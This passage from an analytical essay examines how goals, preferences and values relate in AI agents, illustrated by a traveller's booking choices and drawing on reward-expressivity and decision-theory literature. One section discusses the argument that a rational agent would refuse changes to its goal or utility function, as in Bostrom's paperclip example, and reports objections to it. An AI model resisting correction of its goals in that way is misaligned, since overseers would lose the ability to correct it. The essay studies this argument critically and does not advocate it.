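The acceptable bookings score a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones score a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable bookings can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Giving less weight to the return leg doesn't help. Recording how Ana travelled out as part of the state solves the problem, because the reward for the return leg can then depend on her outbound travel.

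Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also found an efficient procedure that either produces a suitable reward function or correctly reports that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments and none that works in both. This makes a reduction harder to defend, since Ana's goal of arriving on time doesn't become a different goal when the timetable changes.

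By a weaker standard, encoding is almost always possible. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any single policy that fixes one action in each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. A designer could reward the agent for following the policy, but would then have to know in advance what the agent should do in every state, which is what a goal is supposed to help the agent work out. Skalse and Abate prefer to ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly, because a learning program often fails to find the best policy.

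### The conditions for a step-by-step reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can reproduce. They start with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of a utility function u, the fifth axiom requires that

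u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here t·A is the history A with the step t added at the beginning, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. An earlier step can therefore weaken or remove a preference between later histories, but it can't reverse it. Ana's wish for one train and one flight breaks this condition, because she prefers to return by plane if she went out by train, and by train if she went out by plane.

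If preferences satisfy only the first four axioms, a reward that depends on the whole history can still represent them. The reward for each step is the resulting change in the utility of the history so far. This makes the reward hypothesis almost trivially true, but the agent may have to remember everything that has happened to it.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) restates the fifth axiom as a property of the utility function, for preferences that satisfy the other four. Its method also lets decisions depend on an accumulated total. Abel and Ho explain that this suits goals such as keeping a quantity within a range.

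Skalse and Abate consider agents with several objectives and prove that one Markov reward can replace several only if the agent ranks policies by a weighted sum of the original rewards. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express strict priorities, a count of how many thresholds a policy reaches, or the aim of maximising one reward while keeping another above a minimum. People often state goals in these ways, for example "get me there by nine, and then as cheaply as possible".

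Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". Ana might want to be able to get home at any point on her trip, even if she never uses the option. If the designer knows the environment completely, an ordinary reward function can penalise every state from which the agent can't return. But no single reward function does this correctly in all environments.

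A designer can express more with several rewards than with one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can pick out any set of policies, provided that each policy fixes one action per state. This covers tasks like Ana's return trip, for which an assistant could count train legs and flights separately and require one of each. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity axiom and obtain rewards in order of priority. The agent compares the highest-priority totals and considers the next ones only to break a tie. This lets a designer put achieving a goal first and saving time second, but it can be extreme. If the flight had a 96% chance of getting Ana there on time and the train 95%, the assistant would have to book the flight at any price.

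In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formats for specifying an agent's objectives. The formats differ in which tasks they can express. For example, temporal logic can express some tasks that average reward per step cannot, and vice versa. The researchers found no format that was both highly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current methods.

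These theorems bear only indirectly on whether goals can be reduced to preferences. Bowling and colleagues assume that goals are preferences over histories, while Abel and Ho treat reward as the form of a goal and a preference ordering over policies as its meaning. The results therefore show which preferences can be expressed by a particular form of reward. A preference ordering can often capture a task that a Markov reward can't, as with Ana's return trip. When a reward does capture a task, it reproduces a ranking of behaviour, but this doesn't show whether the agent has committed itself to anything.

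### Preferences as lists of goals

The reverse reduction starts from a ranking and looks for goals that reproduce it. Ana's colleague Ben prefers the flight to the train and the train to video. We can turn his ranking into three goals, each of the form "do at least as well as x":

| Outcome | At least as well as the flight | At least as well as the train | At least as well as video |
|---|---|---|---|
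| Flight | Met | Met | Met |
| Train | Not met | Met | Met |
| Video | Not met | Not met | Met |

Suppose an assistant goes through the goals from left to right and achieves the first one it can. It will book the flight if there is one, book the train if there are no flights, and set up a video call if Ben can't travel. We can do the same for any complete ranking of finitely many outcomes by writing one goal for each outcome, from best to worst, and deleting duplicates where outcomes are tied.

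But the goals have to be in the right order. If "at least as well as video" came first, the assistant could stop at video even when a flight was available. The correct order is Ben's ranking, with "do at least as well as" added to each item. Giving one goal priority over another is a comparison, so the list still contains a ranking.

An assistant could count how many goals each outcome meets instead of using priorities. The flight meets three, the train two and video one, which gives the right order. But the assistant can only tell that the flight does at least as well as the train if it already knows how Ben ranks them. Without the ranking, the goals become "take the flight", "take the train" and "attend by video". Each outcome then meets one goal, so the assistant needs priorities again.

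Goals of the form "do at least as well as x" can also reproduce a preferential gap, as long as we neither count the goals nor put them in order. Ana prefers the €115 flight to the €120 flight but can't rank either against the train. The €115 flight meets both flight goals, the €120 flight meets only its own, and the train meets only its own. If one outcome is better than another only when it meets all the same goals and at least one more, the €115 flight is better than the €120 flight, and neither is ranked against the train. If the goals were put in strict order, the train would be ranked against both flights.

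Strict priorities can also misrank gambles. Ben's utilities were 1 for the flight, 0.8 for the train and 0 for video, so he prefers an even chance of flight or train to an 85% chance of the flight with video otherwise. An assistant that gives strict priority to "at least as well as the flight" would choose the 85% gamble, because it is more likely to meet that goal. We can correct this by instead giving that goal a weight of 0.2 and "at least as well as the train" a weight of 0.8. The even chance then scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the other gamble scores 0.85. But these weights are just the differences between Ben's utilities, 1 − 0.8 and 0.8 − 0.

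The construction thus represents Ben's preferences, but it doesn't explain where they come from, because we need them to specify the goals. It also fails as a definition, because Ana prefers a dry Monday to a wet one but hasn't set herself to bring about dry weather, and couldn't if she tried.

### Aspiration levels and soft goals

An agent may do well with far fewer goals than a complete ranking would require. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. He called this satisficing. Wellman and Doyle describe goals in his theory as aspiration levels, or thresholds for satisfactory utility. If Ben sets his threshold at the train, his only goal is to do at least as well as the train, so he can book the train or the flight, whichever he finds first.

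Using a threshold saves Ben time but doesn't account for his preference for the flight. He can use his ranking to see which outcomes pass a given threshold, but not to decide where to set it, which depends on how long he has to search and how likely he is to find something better. A designer who knew these facts could derive the threshold from Ben's preferences. Aspiration levels are therefore a good case for reduction by derivation but a poor one for replacement, because an agent that dropped its threshold would no longer know when to stop looking.

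Planning researchers also use goals that an agent doesn't have to achieve. *Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains* (2023) distinguishes hard goals, which a plan must meet, from soft goals, which are wishes the planner should take into account, such as keeping the offices in a building clean. It also calls soft goals "preferences", a name that fits because a planner that can't achieve them all has to compare them.

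Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, argue that planners don't need soft goals as a separate category. Ana's trip shows how a soft goal can be translated into a hard goal and costs. Suppose that eating with her family on Sunday evening is a soft goal worth €30 to her. We replace it with the hard goal of having settled dinner, which the assistant can achieve for nothing if she eats with them or by adding a €30 charge if she doesn't. If only dinner and fares count, the flight costs €120 and the train, which makes her miss dinner, costs €180 + €30 = €210. The assistant would choose the train only if its fare fell below €90. It would make the same choices if it treated dinner as a soft goal worth €30, because the charge preserves Ana's preference.

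### Whether a rational agent can change its goal

The difference between goals and preferences matters for a well-known argument about advanced AI. An agent that always maximises expected utility would use its current utility function to judge any action that would change that function. After the change it would pursue something else, which would usually be worse by the current function, so it would refuse. The argument is often taken to show that a rational agent never changes its goal. In Nick Bostrom's example, that goal is to make as many paper clips as possible.

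Wolfhart Totschnig disputes this picture in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). According to Dennis in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), Totschnig argues that a fully autonomous agent could change its goals and would be guided by its values in doing so. Dennis, a computer scientist, replies that "goal" in this debate means a utility function. In AI planning and much other work on agents, a goal is usually a state of the world that an agent either achieves or doesn't. A goal in this sense would be to make enough paper clips, rather than as many as possible.

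In this sense of "goal", rational agents change their goals all the time. An agent that has made enough paper clips loses nothing by moving on to another task. The argument still applies to some extent before the agent has finished, because abandoning the goal would make it less likely that there will ever be enough paper clips. But even a committed agent can give up a goal that has become impossible or that it no longer has a reason to pursue, as Ana does when the organisers cancel the conference.

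An agent can even change its goals in this way while its utility function stays the same. Suppose the assistant's utility function assigns value to Ana's arrival only if the conference takes place. When the assistant learns of the cancellation, it stops looking for tickets, although its utility function hasn't changed. Dennis makes a similar point about an agent with the fixed aim of serving humanity. It might make paper clips until there were enough and then turn to something more useful, and many people would call such an agent fully autonomous. So even if we grant that an agent's utility function is stable, it doesn't follow that its goals are stable.

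Dennis also doubts that utility functions would be stable. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent might change its function by accident. Defenders of the argument can accept this, because their claim is about what the agent would knowingly choose. Her more serious objection is that real agents have limited time and face risks they can't calculate, so they are unlikely to choose purely by maximising expected utility. Such an agent might knowingly take an action that changes its utility function. The argument could still hold for perfect maximisers, but this objection makes it a weaker guide to the systems people will build.

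Totschnig's proposal that values guide changes in an agent's goals is harder to assess. Dennis notes that researchers have no widely agreed method for giving a planning agent new goals to choose from. Existing systems generally use values to restrict how an agent pursues its goals, but she sees no reason in principle why values couldn't also lead it to adopt new ones.

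## Whether values can be reduced to preferences, or preferences to values

If a train and a flight cost the same and leave at the same time, but the train emits less, Ana takes the train. We would ordinarily explain this by saying that she values environmental care. Someone who takes preferences as basic could say instead that Ana prefers lower emissions, all else being equal, and leave values out of the explanation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls such views preferentist. The argument for them has two premises and a conclusion:

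1. A value affects what an agent does only through how the agent ranks its options.
2. A ranking of options is a preference ordering.
3. So once we have an agent's complete preferences, its values have nothing left to do.

An honest person often doesn't consider lying at all, which may seem to count against the first premise. But a preferentist can describe that person as ranking every honest plan above every dishonest one, which leads to the same choices.

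The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. Rain affects a crop only through the moisture in the soil. A farmer who has measured that moisture can predict this week's growth without knowing whether it rained, but has to know about the rain to predict next week's moisture. In the same way, if we already know Ana's preferences, knowing her values may not help us predict a single choice, but may still help us explain how she came to have those preferences and when they will change.

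Much AI research proceeds as if preferences were enough. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The sample came from papers that cite four influential works, one of which is about learning from human preferences, so it probably overstates how common the practice is elsewhere. Researchers can also use preferences as a stand-in without accepting the argument above, because comparisons between two answers are easy to collect.

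A bare ranking is an easy target for critics, since it doesn't show why the train comes first. A more careful preferentist defines utility over attributes that matter to the agent's values:

u(o) = F(a₁(o), a₂(o), …, aₙ(o))

For Ana, a₁ might be an outcome's emissions, a₂ its price and a₃ her hours at home. F combines them into one number, as the weighted trip scores did. The utility function now generates her preferences instead of just recording them, so a preferentist can explain why the train ranks first and predict how Ana will rank new journeys. On this version, valuing environmental care means having a function F that rises as emissions fall. How much she values it is the rate at which she would trade emissions for money, and that rate consists of preferences, such as a preference for avoiding a kilogram of CO2 over saving €1.

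### Two travellers with the same ranking

Suppose Dana and Farid both rank the night train above the flight. Dana wants to keep her emissions down, while Farid is afraid of flying. An airline then introduces a flight with no emissions, at the same price and time as the old one. Dana switches to it, because it is cheaper than the train and gives her more time at home. Farid stays with the train. Their original rankings were identical, so nobody could have predicted this difference from them.

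The preferentist replies that Dana and Farid never had the same preferences. A complete set of preferences covers all possible options, including flights that don't exist yet, and Dana would have ranked a zero-emission flight above the train all along. This is right, provided that the preferentist doesn't describe the options too finely. If "a flight taken out of concern for the climate" counted as a separate option, any difference in values would be a difference in preferences, and the claim that values reduce to preferences would be trivial. *What We Choose, What We Prefer* similarly requires any account of preference to leave it possible to violate the axioms of rational choice.

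But Dana can't have stored all these preferences, because a complete ranking would be far too long, as in Pollock's calculation. A preferentist could compare her, as Gustafsson does, to a calculator that doesn't store every sum. But the calculator still needs a procedure for adding, and something in Dana must likewise produce her ranking when she first hears of the new flight. The obvious candidate is her concern for the climate, together with her belief about the flight's emissions.

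The attribute-based version can accept this, since Dana can compute her ranking from F. But that version then no longer supports the claim that values play no role. A designer can't replace F and its attributes with the rankings they produce, because the agent would lose its way of ranking new options.

Not every attribute in F corresponds to a value, either. Farid's function must include an attribute for being in the air, but he may think his fear is silly. He would gladly take a harmless pill that removed it, and then fly. Dana would refuse a pill that stopped her caring about the climate. This difference is close to Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing, and the preferentist can try to capture it with preferences about preferences. Farid prefers not to have his aversion to flying, while Dana is content with her preference for low emissions.

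Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, discuss several repairs of this kind. Some economists exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, and other theorists correct preferences for bias or appeal to preferences about preferences. Edelman and colleagues object that each repair requires a judgement that the preferences themselves don't supply, such as which conditions disqualify a choice. The objection seems too strong in Farid's case, because his own wish to be rid of his fear supplies that judgement. It has more force when the same influence shapes both a person's preferences and her preferences about them. Someone who puts her career before her relationships because of social pressure may also want to be a person who does so, and her preferences would then look just like those of someone with real ambition.

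### Thin preferences and thick values

A thin evaluative concept, such as "better", evaluates something without describing it, while a thick concept does both. Calling someone honest, for example, describes how she behaves and praises her for it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* counts preference as thin and most values as thick, including health, beauty and humour.

Applying a thick concept can take a lot of reasoning. To judge whether a research paper is novel, a reader has to compare it with what people in the field already knew. To judge whether an action is helpful, an observer has to work out what the recipient was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. A ranking of papers by novelty records the results of such judgements but doesn't show how to judge the next paper.

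A preferentist might try to split each thick concept into a description and a preference for whatever fits it. This works quite well for thrift, where the description is mostly about money. Honesty is harder to split. Suppose a guest praises a dull meal, or a doctor leaves out a remote risk. Whether either was dishonest depends partly on what the listener was entitled to expect, which is an evaluative question. If we can't complete the description without asking what honesty requires, a preference for honest conduct presupposes the value and can't define it.

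The difficulty is less serious for reduction by representation, because a utility function can take any judgement as an input, however complicated the reasoning behind it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself suggests that large language models might approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts, so a designer could use a model's assessment of honesty as one of the attributes in F. The complexity of thick concepts is therefore a problem for designers who rely on a few easily measured attributes, but not for every use of a utility function.

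### Incommensurable values

A separate objection is that some values have no common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws on the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang for this objection, and gives the example of a person who can either stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Each option may be good and bad in such different ways that neither is better overall, and they may not be equally good either.

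Ana's choice is less dramatic but has the same structure. She has a preferential gap between the €180 train and the flight, and a €5 discount on the flight doesn't make her prefer it. The table shows how the options compare when an assistant scores them with a weighted sum, using three sets of weights for environmental care, thrift and family time.

| Weights | Train, €180 | Flight, €120 | Flight, €115 |
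|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| 0.375, 0.2, 0.425 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.425 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.520 | 0.528 |

The train wins at both fares in the first row, and the flight wins at both in the last. I chose the weights in the middle row to produce a tie, but the discount breaks it.

 

No other weights would do better. Any two totals are either equal or unequal, and if they are equal, a small discount makes them unequal as long as thrift has some weight. The formula closes Ana's gap because the designer has assumed that she has an exact rate of exchange between emissions and time at home. The assistant therefore can't use it to learn how she compares the two.

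A preferentist can drop the assumption that preferences are complete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people neither have nor need complete preferences in many everyday cases. An assistant that keeps all three sets of weights has a gap in its preferences at both fares, as Ana does. Incommensurable values are therefore a problem for a single utility function and for an argument that starts from complete preferences, but incomplete preferences can represent the gap. They don't show what caused it, so the assistant can't tell whether to give Ana more time to think or to explain a conflict between her values.

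Refusing to trade one thing for another is different from being unable to compare them. London and Heidari mention Kantian views on which respect for people forbids putting a monetary value on some of their interests. Someone who holds such a view may still have complete preferences, because she ranks every outcome that respects those interests above every outcome that doesn't. But her preferences violate the continuity axiom, so an ordinary utility function can't represent them.

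### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which represent values in a structured way and separate them from passing tastes, fads and addictions. They contrast these models with preference orderings and with plain text, such as a list of principles that a language model can interpret in many ways.

They mainly want to add the reasons that connect values. A person may value honesty because it enables trust, or look after her health to be there for her children. If Ana's assistant knew why she values hours at home, it could see when they matter less. Reasons also matter when groups disagree. A preference ordering can record that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but it leaves out the arguments about truth-seeking and human dignity that might bring the groups closer.

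Another argument against reducing values to preferences starts from how we learn what someone prefers. Nobody can ask about every pair of options, so an interviewer has to choose a few. To find out whether someone values integrity, the interviewer might ask whether she would tell a hurtful truth or keep a promise under pressure, but has to understand integrity to know that these are good questions. But the interviewer's need for the concept doesn't show that the other person's integrity is anything more than her preferences, just as a doctor's need for medical theory when choosing tests doesn't show what an illness consists of.

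Thick models need a standard for separating values from addictions, and people disagree about borderline cases such as ambition or the pursuit of status. Edelman and colleagues compare the standard to a grammar, which constrains what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. But a grammar that excluded some people's deepest concerns would not be neutral. They also describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Tan Zhi-Xuan is a lead author of both *Full-Stack Alignment* and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, so the two papers are better read as one developing position than as independent support for it.

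### Defences of preferences

Critics also accuse preferentists of arguing in a circle. One speaker in the online dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* complains that theorists infer an agent's preferences from its choices and then cite those preferences to explain the same choices. The other speaker suggests two defences of expected utility theory. The theory may describe an ideal that real agents can approach but never reach, or it may be a simplified model, like that of an ideal gas, to which we can add details about particular agents. Both are good reasons to keep using the theory, but neither supports reducing values to preferences, just as the ideal gas model's success in treating molecules as points doesn't show that they have no size.

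*Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), a forum post, places values before preferences. It treats values as the inputs to whatever process produces an agent's decisions, and preferences as regularities that can be seen in its actions afterwards. The one exception it allows is that people can notice their own preferences and take them into account. A commenter objects that these inputs, which the post traces to mechanisms in the brain, aren't what people normally mean by values. The commenter thinks values and preferences both belong to a higher level of description, at which we describe people rather than neurons. This fairly defends preferences against the charge that they are mere by-products, but two notions can belong to the same level without either reducing to the other, as beliefs and desires do.

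### Deriving preferences from properties

The reverse reduction tries to obtain preferences from values. The most precise attempt comes from Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from*, who start from the properties of the options. A property is something that an option either has or lacks, such as being vegetarian. In any situation, an agent bases its preferences on only some of these properties, which Dietrich and List call motivationally salient. We can write M for the set of salient properties. The agent also has a weighing relation, written ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. The theory then says that

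x ≽<sub>M</sub> y if and only if {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}

In words, the agent weakly prefers x to y when the salient properties of x rank at least as high as those of y.

For Dana's trip, suppose the possible properties are "green" (under 50 kg of CO2), "cheap" (under €150) and "home" (at home for dinner on Sunday). The train has only the first property, the original flight has the other two, and the zero-emission flight has all three. Suppose Dana's weighing relation ranks {green, cheap, home} first, then {green}, then {cheap, home}, then having none of them. If all three properties are salient, she prefers the train to the original flight but switches to the zero-emission flight. The same relation makes her prefer even the original flight to the train if she has forgotten about emissions for the moment, because the train then has no salient properties.

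Dietrich and List show that their theory follows from two axioms:

- Axiom 1: An agent is indifferent between two options with the same salient properties.
- Axiom 2: If further properties become salient but neither option has any of them, the agent's preference between the two options stays the same.

Suppose that whenever two sets of properties could each be salient for an agent, the properties they share could also be salient on their own. Then the agent's preferences across all its possible states satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates them.

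Axiom 1 excludes preferences that don't rest on any difference the agent takes into account. Axiom 2 excludes changes of preference that come from thinking about something neither option offers. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) consider a possible counterexample to Axiom 2. A man prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant, and neither serves wine. He then starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux. This makes him think about food in a more sophisticated way, and he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant. They reply that a second property, having sophisticated food, has also become salient, and the vegan restaurant has it.

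This reply is plausible here, but a theorist who could always add another property would never have to admit that an agent had violated the axiom. Dietrich and List accept that the theory needs further assumptions before anyone can test it. For example, if at most three properties are salient at once, there are only 2³ = 8 combinations, so the agent can't sort the options into more than eight levels of preference. If a person consistently distinguished nine levels, the theory and that assumption couldn't both be true.

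Dietrich and List also discuss a stronger version of Axiom 2, under which a preference stays the same if both options have the new property or both lack it. This would exclude interactions between properties. Wellman and Doyle's raincoat case shows why that is too strict. Someone who takes into account that she will be out in the rain either way may start to prefer wearing the coat, even though both options share that property. Dietrich and List generally defend only the weaker axiom, which permits this change.

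Even with both axioms, the weighing relation can be circular. In another of their examples, a buyer chooses among a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and green, and a hybrid that is big and green. When only speed and size are salient, she ranks the Beetle above the hybrid, so speed outweighs size. When only size and greenness are salient, she ranks the Hummer above the Beetle, so size outweighs greenness. When only speed and greenness are salient, she ranks the hybrid above the Hummer, so greenness outweighs speed. Her preferences are transitive in each state, but the weighing relation behind them isn't, so her values have no consistent ordering. The circle would disappear if there were also cars with just one of the three properties, because she would then have to rank them all when all three properties were salient.

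### Tastes, picks and changes of context

Some preferences don't seem to rest on values. Someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea may simply like the taste. Dietrich and List's theory can cover this case by treating "tastes of coffee" as a salient property that the weighing relation ranks above "tastes of peppermint". But a taste for coffee isn't a general standard for judging many different options, and this ranking merely repeats the preference it is supposed to explain. If the drinker values enjoyment and believes she will enjoy coffee more, her preference does draw on a general standard, but she enjoys coffee more because of her palate, not her values. So the theory can derive preferences from properties even where it doesn't derive them from values.

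When two 20:00 flights differ only in airline, and Ana doesn't care about airlines, Axiom 1 implies that she is indifferent between them, yet she still picks one arbitrarily. The theory can allow this if a preference is an evaluation, because her pick then doesn't express a preference. If a preference were a disposition to choose, as Samuelson proposed, and Ana regularly picked the first flight on the list, we would have to treat "first on the list" as a property that motivates her. That may accurately describe her habits, but she doesn't value a flight's position on the list.

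The theory is most successful at explaining how preferences change with context. Standard rational choice theory explains a change of preference as a response to new information. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects that, once inside, the attractions of wine would become salient and reverse his preference for not drinking. He wouldn't learn anything new about wine in the bar, so new information can't explain the reversal. A change in which properties are salient to him can explain it, even though his weighing relation stays the same.

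It is less clear what in this theory corresponds to an agent's values. Dietrich and List apply the theory to a game in which two players each receive 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose a player's weighing relation adds up whatever payoffs are salient. If only her own payoff is salient, she defects. If the other player's payoff is salient too, she cooperates, because this raises the total from 3 to 4 when the other player cooperates and from 2 to 3 when the other player defects. We would normally say that a selfish player and a generous one have different values, yet here they have the same weighing relation.

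The difference must lie in which properties are salient, but an agent can hold a value even when the properties it concerns aren't salient. When Ana is running to catch a flight, she may think only about the time, but she still values environmental care. A value is more like a lasting view about which properties deserve attention. Dietrich and List allow for this by distinguishing the properties that motivate an agent in a given context from those that ought to. If Ana's own calm judgement determines which properties ought to motivate her, the result is close to Watson's account of her values. Edelman and colleagues likewise include "values as attentional policies" among their examples of thick models.

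### Is the weighing relation a preference?

Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, describes Dietrich and List's theory as a version of multi-attribute utility theory, an established method for scoring options by their attributes, in which the relevant attributes can change. He likes that method but doubts that the theory explains an agent's reasons. Suppose a café serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones, and you prefer coffee for its taste. A theorist could treat cup colour as the only salient property and still predict your choice. To rule this out, the theorist has to say that a property is salient only if it is one of your reasons, but then the theory takes reasons for granted.

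Schwarz also points out that many reasons aren't properties of this kind. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but it will rain whether or not you carry one. If we describe the outcomes fully, one is better because you stay dry and warm. The rain only indicates that an umbrella will help. The theory therefore covers what ultimately matters to an agent and has to be combined with beliefs about which actions bring that about, as Ana's values have to be combined with facts about emissions and fares.

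Dietrich and List themselves raise the most important difficulty for reducing preferences to values. They note that the weighing relation can be reinterpreted as a deeper, stable preference between options as the agent sees them. Someone who can't tell a caffè latte from a flat white sees a single option and is indifferent between the two drinks. If she learns to tell them apart, the same deeper preference may rank one above the other. On this interpretation, the theory derives preferences from other preferences and facts about how the agent perceives its options. Dietrich and List say that the choice between the two interpretations is partly subjective, and that psychology may have to decide it.

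The weighing relation can also represent judgements about which combinations of properties are better. This fits values more naturally, because Ana can come to think that such a judgement was mistaken. But people don't always prefer what they judge to be better. The viewer, for example, watches another episode despite thinking that sleep matters more tonight. So to derive preferences from judgements, we have to assume that the judgements motivate the agent. We can avoid this assumption by deriving preferences from deeper preferences, but then preferences remain part of the account. Either way, we need some comparison of the values' importance as well as a list of them.

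### "Better" as "fittingly preferred"

Some philosophers hold a fitting-preference analysis of value, on which A is better than B if and only if it is fitting to prefer A to B, meaning that A merits the preference. David Hume wrote, in a passage that Dietrich and List quote, that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. A supporter of the analysis can agree that someone might consistently have this preference but deny that it is fitting, so the scratched finger remains the better outcome.

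The fitting-attitude analysis concerns what is valuable, not what a particular agent values. A person can value wealth above everything else even if nothing about wealth merits that preference. The analysis also does not reduce value to preferences alone, since "fitting" is itself a normative term.

We could adapt it to agents by saying that Ana values thrift if she believes it is fitting to prefer cheaper options, all else equal. This is close to Rokeach's definition, and it treats valuing as a belief about preferences rather than a preference.

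## Whether values can be reduced to goals, or goals to values

If a friend asks Ana why she is buying a train ticket, she can answer that she wants to be in the city by 09:00 on Monday. If the friend keeps asking why, she can say that she promised to chair a session, and then that people ought to keep their promises. Each answer gives a more general reason for the one before it. The last answer states a value, which may seem to differ from the goal in the first answer only in being more general.

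Many psychologists treat values as a kind of goal. Most of them are interested in values as broad motivational goals or guiding principles, according to Steinert's *Psychology and Value* (2023), and Schwartz's definition of values as desirable goals fits that description. People who write about advanced AI often take a similar view when they call whatever a system ultimately pursues its "terminal goals". An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If values are just terminal goals, a designer needs only one kind of motive instead of two.

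The distinction between terminal and instrumental doesn't match the distinction between values and goals. A climber may want to stand on a summit for its own sake, but she has finished with that goal once she gets there. Someone else may value thrift only because it will help her buy a house, yet she judges coats, holidays and train fares by it. Someone who wants to reduce values to goals does better to define a value as a goal that lasts and covers many situations.

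### Whether every goal comes to an end

Lewin's remark about fairness suggests an objection to reducing values to goals. Ana completes her goal when she gets off the train on Monday, but she never finishes being thrifty or honest.

But some goals can never be completed, such as Ana's maintenance goal of having a valid passport whenever she is abroad. The objection may be appealing partly because, as *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* notes, agent researchers have mostly modelled achievement goals.

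Honesty might then be the maintenance goal of never lying. But if Ana adopts that goal in January and lies in March, the goal becomes impossible, and a committed agent may drop a goal that it believes impossible. Ana is more likely to regret the lie and resolve to do better. That resolution is a new goal, and the natural explanation for why she adopts it is that she valued honesty all along. Thrift is even harder to treat as a maintenance goal, because no single purchase determines whether someone is thrifty.

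Zurek and Mokkas (2021), in *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents*, describe a kind of goal that allows for degrees. In their example, John is thirsty in a bar and cares about happiness and frugality. He has an "abstract goal", which sets a minimum level for each value. Staying thirsty falls short on happiness and drinking two lagers falls short on frugality, so only drinking one lager meets both minimums. John could instead have an "abstract unreachable goal", which keeps both minimums but also requires him to promote one key value, such as happiness, as far as possible. Zurek and Mokkas assume that nothing ever promotes a value completely, so they measure promotion on a scale from 0 up to, but not including, 1, which means John can always aim higher.

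So some goals have no end, and the objection doesn't hold for every goal. But Zurek and Mokkas define abstract goals by the values they concern. We have to know what John values before we can say which minimums make up his goal, so their account can't be used to define valuing happiness as having a goal. It better supports the opposite reduction, of goals to values.

### One value with many goals, one goal with many values

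A single value usually supports many goals. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, use gender equality as an example. It calls for equal pay and equal chances of promotion for equal work, and for an even division of chores at home.

The same goal can also serve different values. *States, Goals and Values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2014) gives the example of someone who walks into a bar on a hot day with the goal of quenching their thirst. Achieving that goal makes the customer happier. In a more extreme situation, the same goal would serve survival, and water might be a better choice than lager.

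These cases show that no value is identical to any one of the specific goals it supports. But values could still be general goals, which are related to their subgoals in the same way. For example, getting fit can involve running, swimming and sleeping more, and someone may swim both to get fit and to see friends.

Montes and colleagues propose building values into software as goals. Their goals use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If an agent values economic equality, it can calculate the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and treat "wealth is equally distributed" as truer the lower the index is. Each goal also has a threshold at which the agent is satisfied. The more an agent cares about equality, the lower the Gini index must be to satisfy it.

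This representation could work well within one setting. But Montes and colleagues describe each goal as a proxy for the value behind it, and the gender example shows why they need to. Suppose an agent with the workplace goals starts helping a family plan its week. The goal "equal pay for equal work" gives it no reason to consider who does the washing-up. In their proposal, a designer gives the agent its goals for each setting, and the designer still has to understand the general standard of gender equality to choose them.

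Conflicts provide a sharper test of whether values are goals. *A Logic of Evaluation* (Lorini, 2021) treats a value as a proposition that an agent considers valuable, such as "greenhouse gas emissions are reduced". Values in this sense resemble goals, since a proposition is either true or false, but an agent can value two things separately without valuing them together. Suppose Mary is planning a party and two of her close friends have just split up. She thinks it valuable to invite each of them, because leaving either out would be unfair, but she doesn't think it valuable to invite both, because the evening would be awkward for everyone. Lorini's logic allows this combination, but Cohen and Levesque's GOAL operator doesn't, because if each friend is invited in all the worlds an agent has chosen, both are invited in all of them.

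An agent can also keep a value after she stops believing that anyone could satisfy it. Lorini asks whether a rational agent can be a fervent pacifist while knowing that human conflict is unavoidable, and offers one logic that permits such values and another in which agents discard them at once. The first logic seems to describe people better. A pacifist who loses hope of universal peace may give up campaigning for it but can go on judging wars by the same standard. She can even judge wars that ended centuries ago, which she has no goal of preventing.

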